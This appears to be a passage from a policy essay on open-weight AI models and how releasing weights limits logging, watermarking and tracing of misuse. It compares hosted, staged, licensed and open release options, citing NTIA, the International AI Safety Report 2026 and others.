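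Logging most use of an open model may still miss most of the harm. Suppose 100,000 people use the model, 90,000 of them through hosts that keep logs, and 100 of them are criminals. If the criminals know about the logs, all 100 will probably be among the 10,000 who run the model themselves. The logs would then cover 90% of users but none of the criminals. In practice, some careless criminals would use the hosts anyway, so the result would be somewhat better.

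For the most capable open models, the claim is mostly false at present. Running a trillion-parameter model for many customers, or running thousands of agents at once, takes a lot of hardware, and governments can find the companies that own it. The exceptions are people willing to run a model slowly on a home server and data centres in countries that don't cooperate.

This advantage is temporary for any given level of ability. A few years from now, a laptop may be able to run a model as capable as one that needs eight H100s today. A rule that applies only above a certain size would miss the smaller model. Gomes makes a similar point about the EU AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Many models that people can run at home fall below that threshold.

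### What each kind of release keeps

Developers have more choices than secrecy and a free download. What they can still track depends on which one they pick.

| Release | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Logs, watermarks, central corrections and the power to close accounts | Replay by outsiders, and use without sending data to a host |
| Hosted first, weights later | The same, until the weights come out | The same control afterwards |
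| Weights under a licence with duties | Records from companies that obey the licence | Records from everyone else |
| Open weights, with records required of hosts | Records of the replies that hosts sell | Records of private runs |
| Open weights with stronger defences | No record, but less harm from each misuse | Tracking by the developer |

Hosted access preserves the most ability to track and verify outputs, provided nobody steals the weights. However, it disadvantages people with good reasons to avoid a host. A hospital may not be allowed to send patients' notes to another company, and researchers learn more from a model whose internals they can examine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that poorer regions may miss out on AI's benefits if developers publish no weights.

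A staged release lets the developer study its logs to see how people misuse the model before it openly releases the weights, which it can't undo. NTIA notes that research into a model's effects on society often takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. The developer could also give some weights only to vetted researchers and fingerprint each copy to identify the recipient if that copy leaks. Waiting is less useful if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

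A licence could require anyone who offers the model to keep logs and leave its watermark in place. Large companies will probably comply, because they have lawyers and assets. NTIA warns that such terms can be hard to enforce, and criminals who run the model on their own laptops will ignore them. A law that put the same duty on hosts would have a similar reach, but hosts couldn't avoid it by choosing a model with a looser licence. Either approach would work much better for the trillion-parameter model than for the 8-billion-parameter one, because far more of the larger model's users need a host.

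The remaining option is to accept that private use will leave no record, and to limit the damage it can do. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data or try to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. The second method has been disappointing so far. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Defences outside the model may be more dependable. A bank that checks unusual payments and a hospital that updates its software are better protected against the misuse of any model, open or closed, and against human attackers. Loke and Casper report that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

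*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tools to trace harmful models and their actions back to their origin, because prevention can't be relied on once weights are public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers are already working on ways to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned or imitated version of another. These methods would help an investigator who has seized a criminal's computer or can query the model online, but they would not identify the writer of a single email.

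How much a release weakens tracking also depends on what people can already download. NTIA judges releases by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what closed models, existing open models and other technologies already pose. Publishing one more 8-billion-parameter model of ordinary ability hardly affects tracking, because anyone who wants to avoid logs already has plenty of models to choose from, but publishing one far better than any other open model affects it much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small increases in risk can still add up to a large one over time.

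In July 2024, NTIA concluded that the US government should watch for risks but not restrict the open models then available. Newer proposals make release depend more on the individual model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues for "selective openness", which would require developers to show that a model is safe before publishing it.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. A host can correct or withdraw its model after launch, but the developer of an open model can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. If the government can review only some models before release, it would make more sense to start with the most capable open ones.
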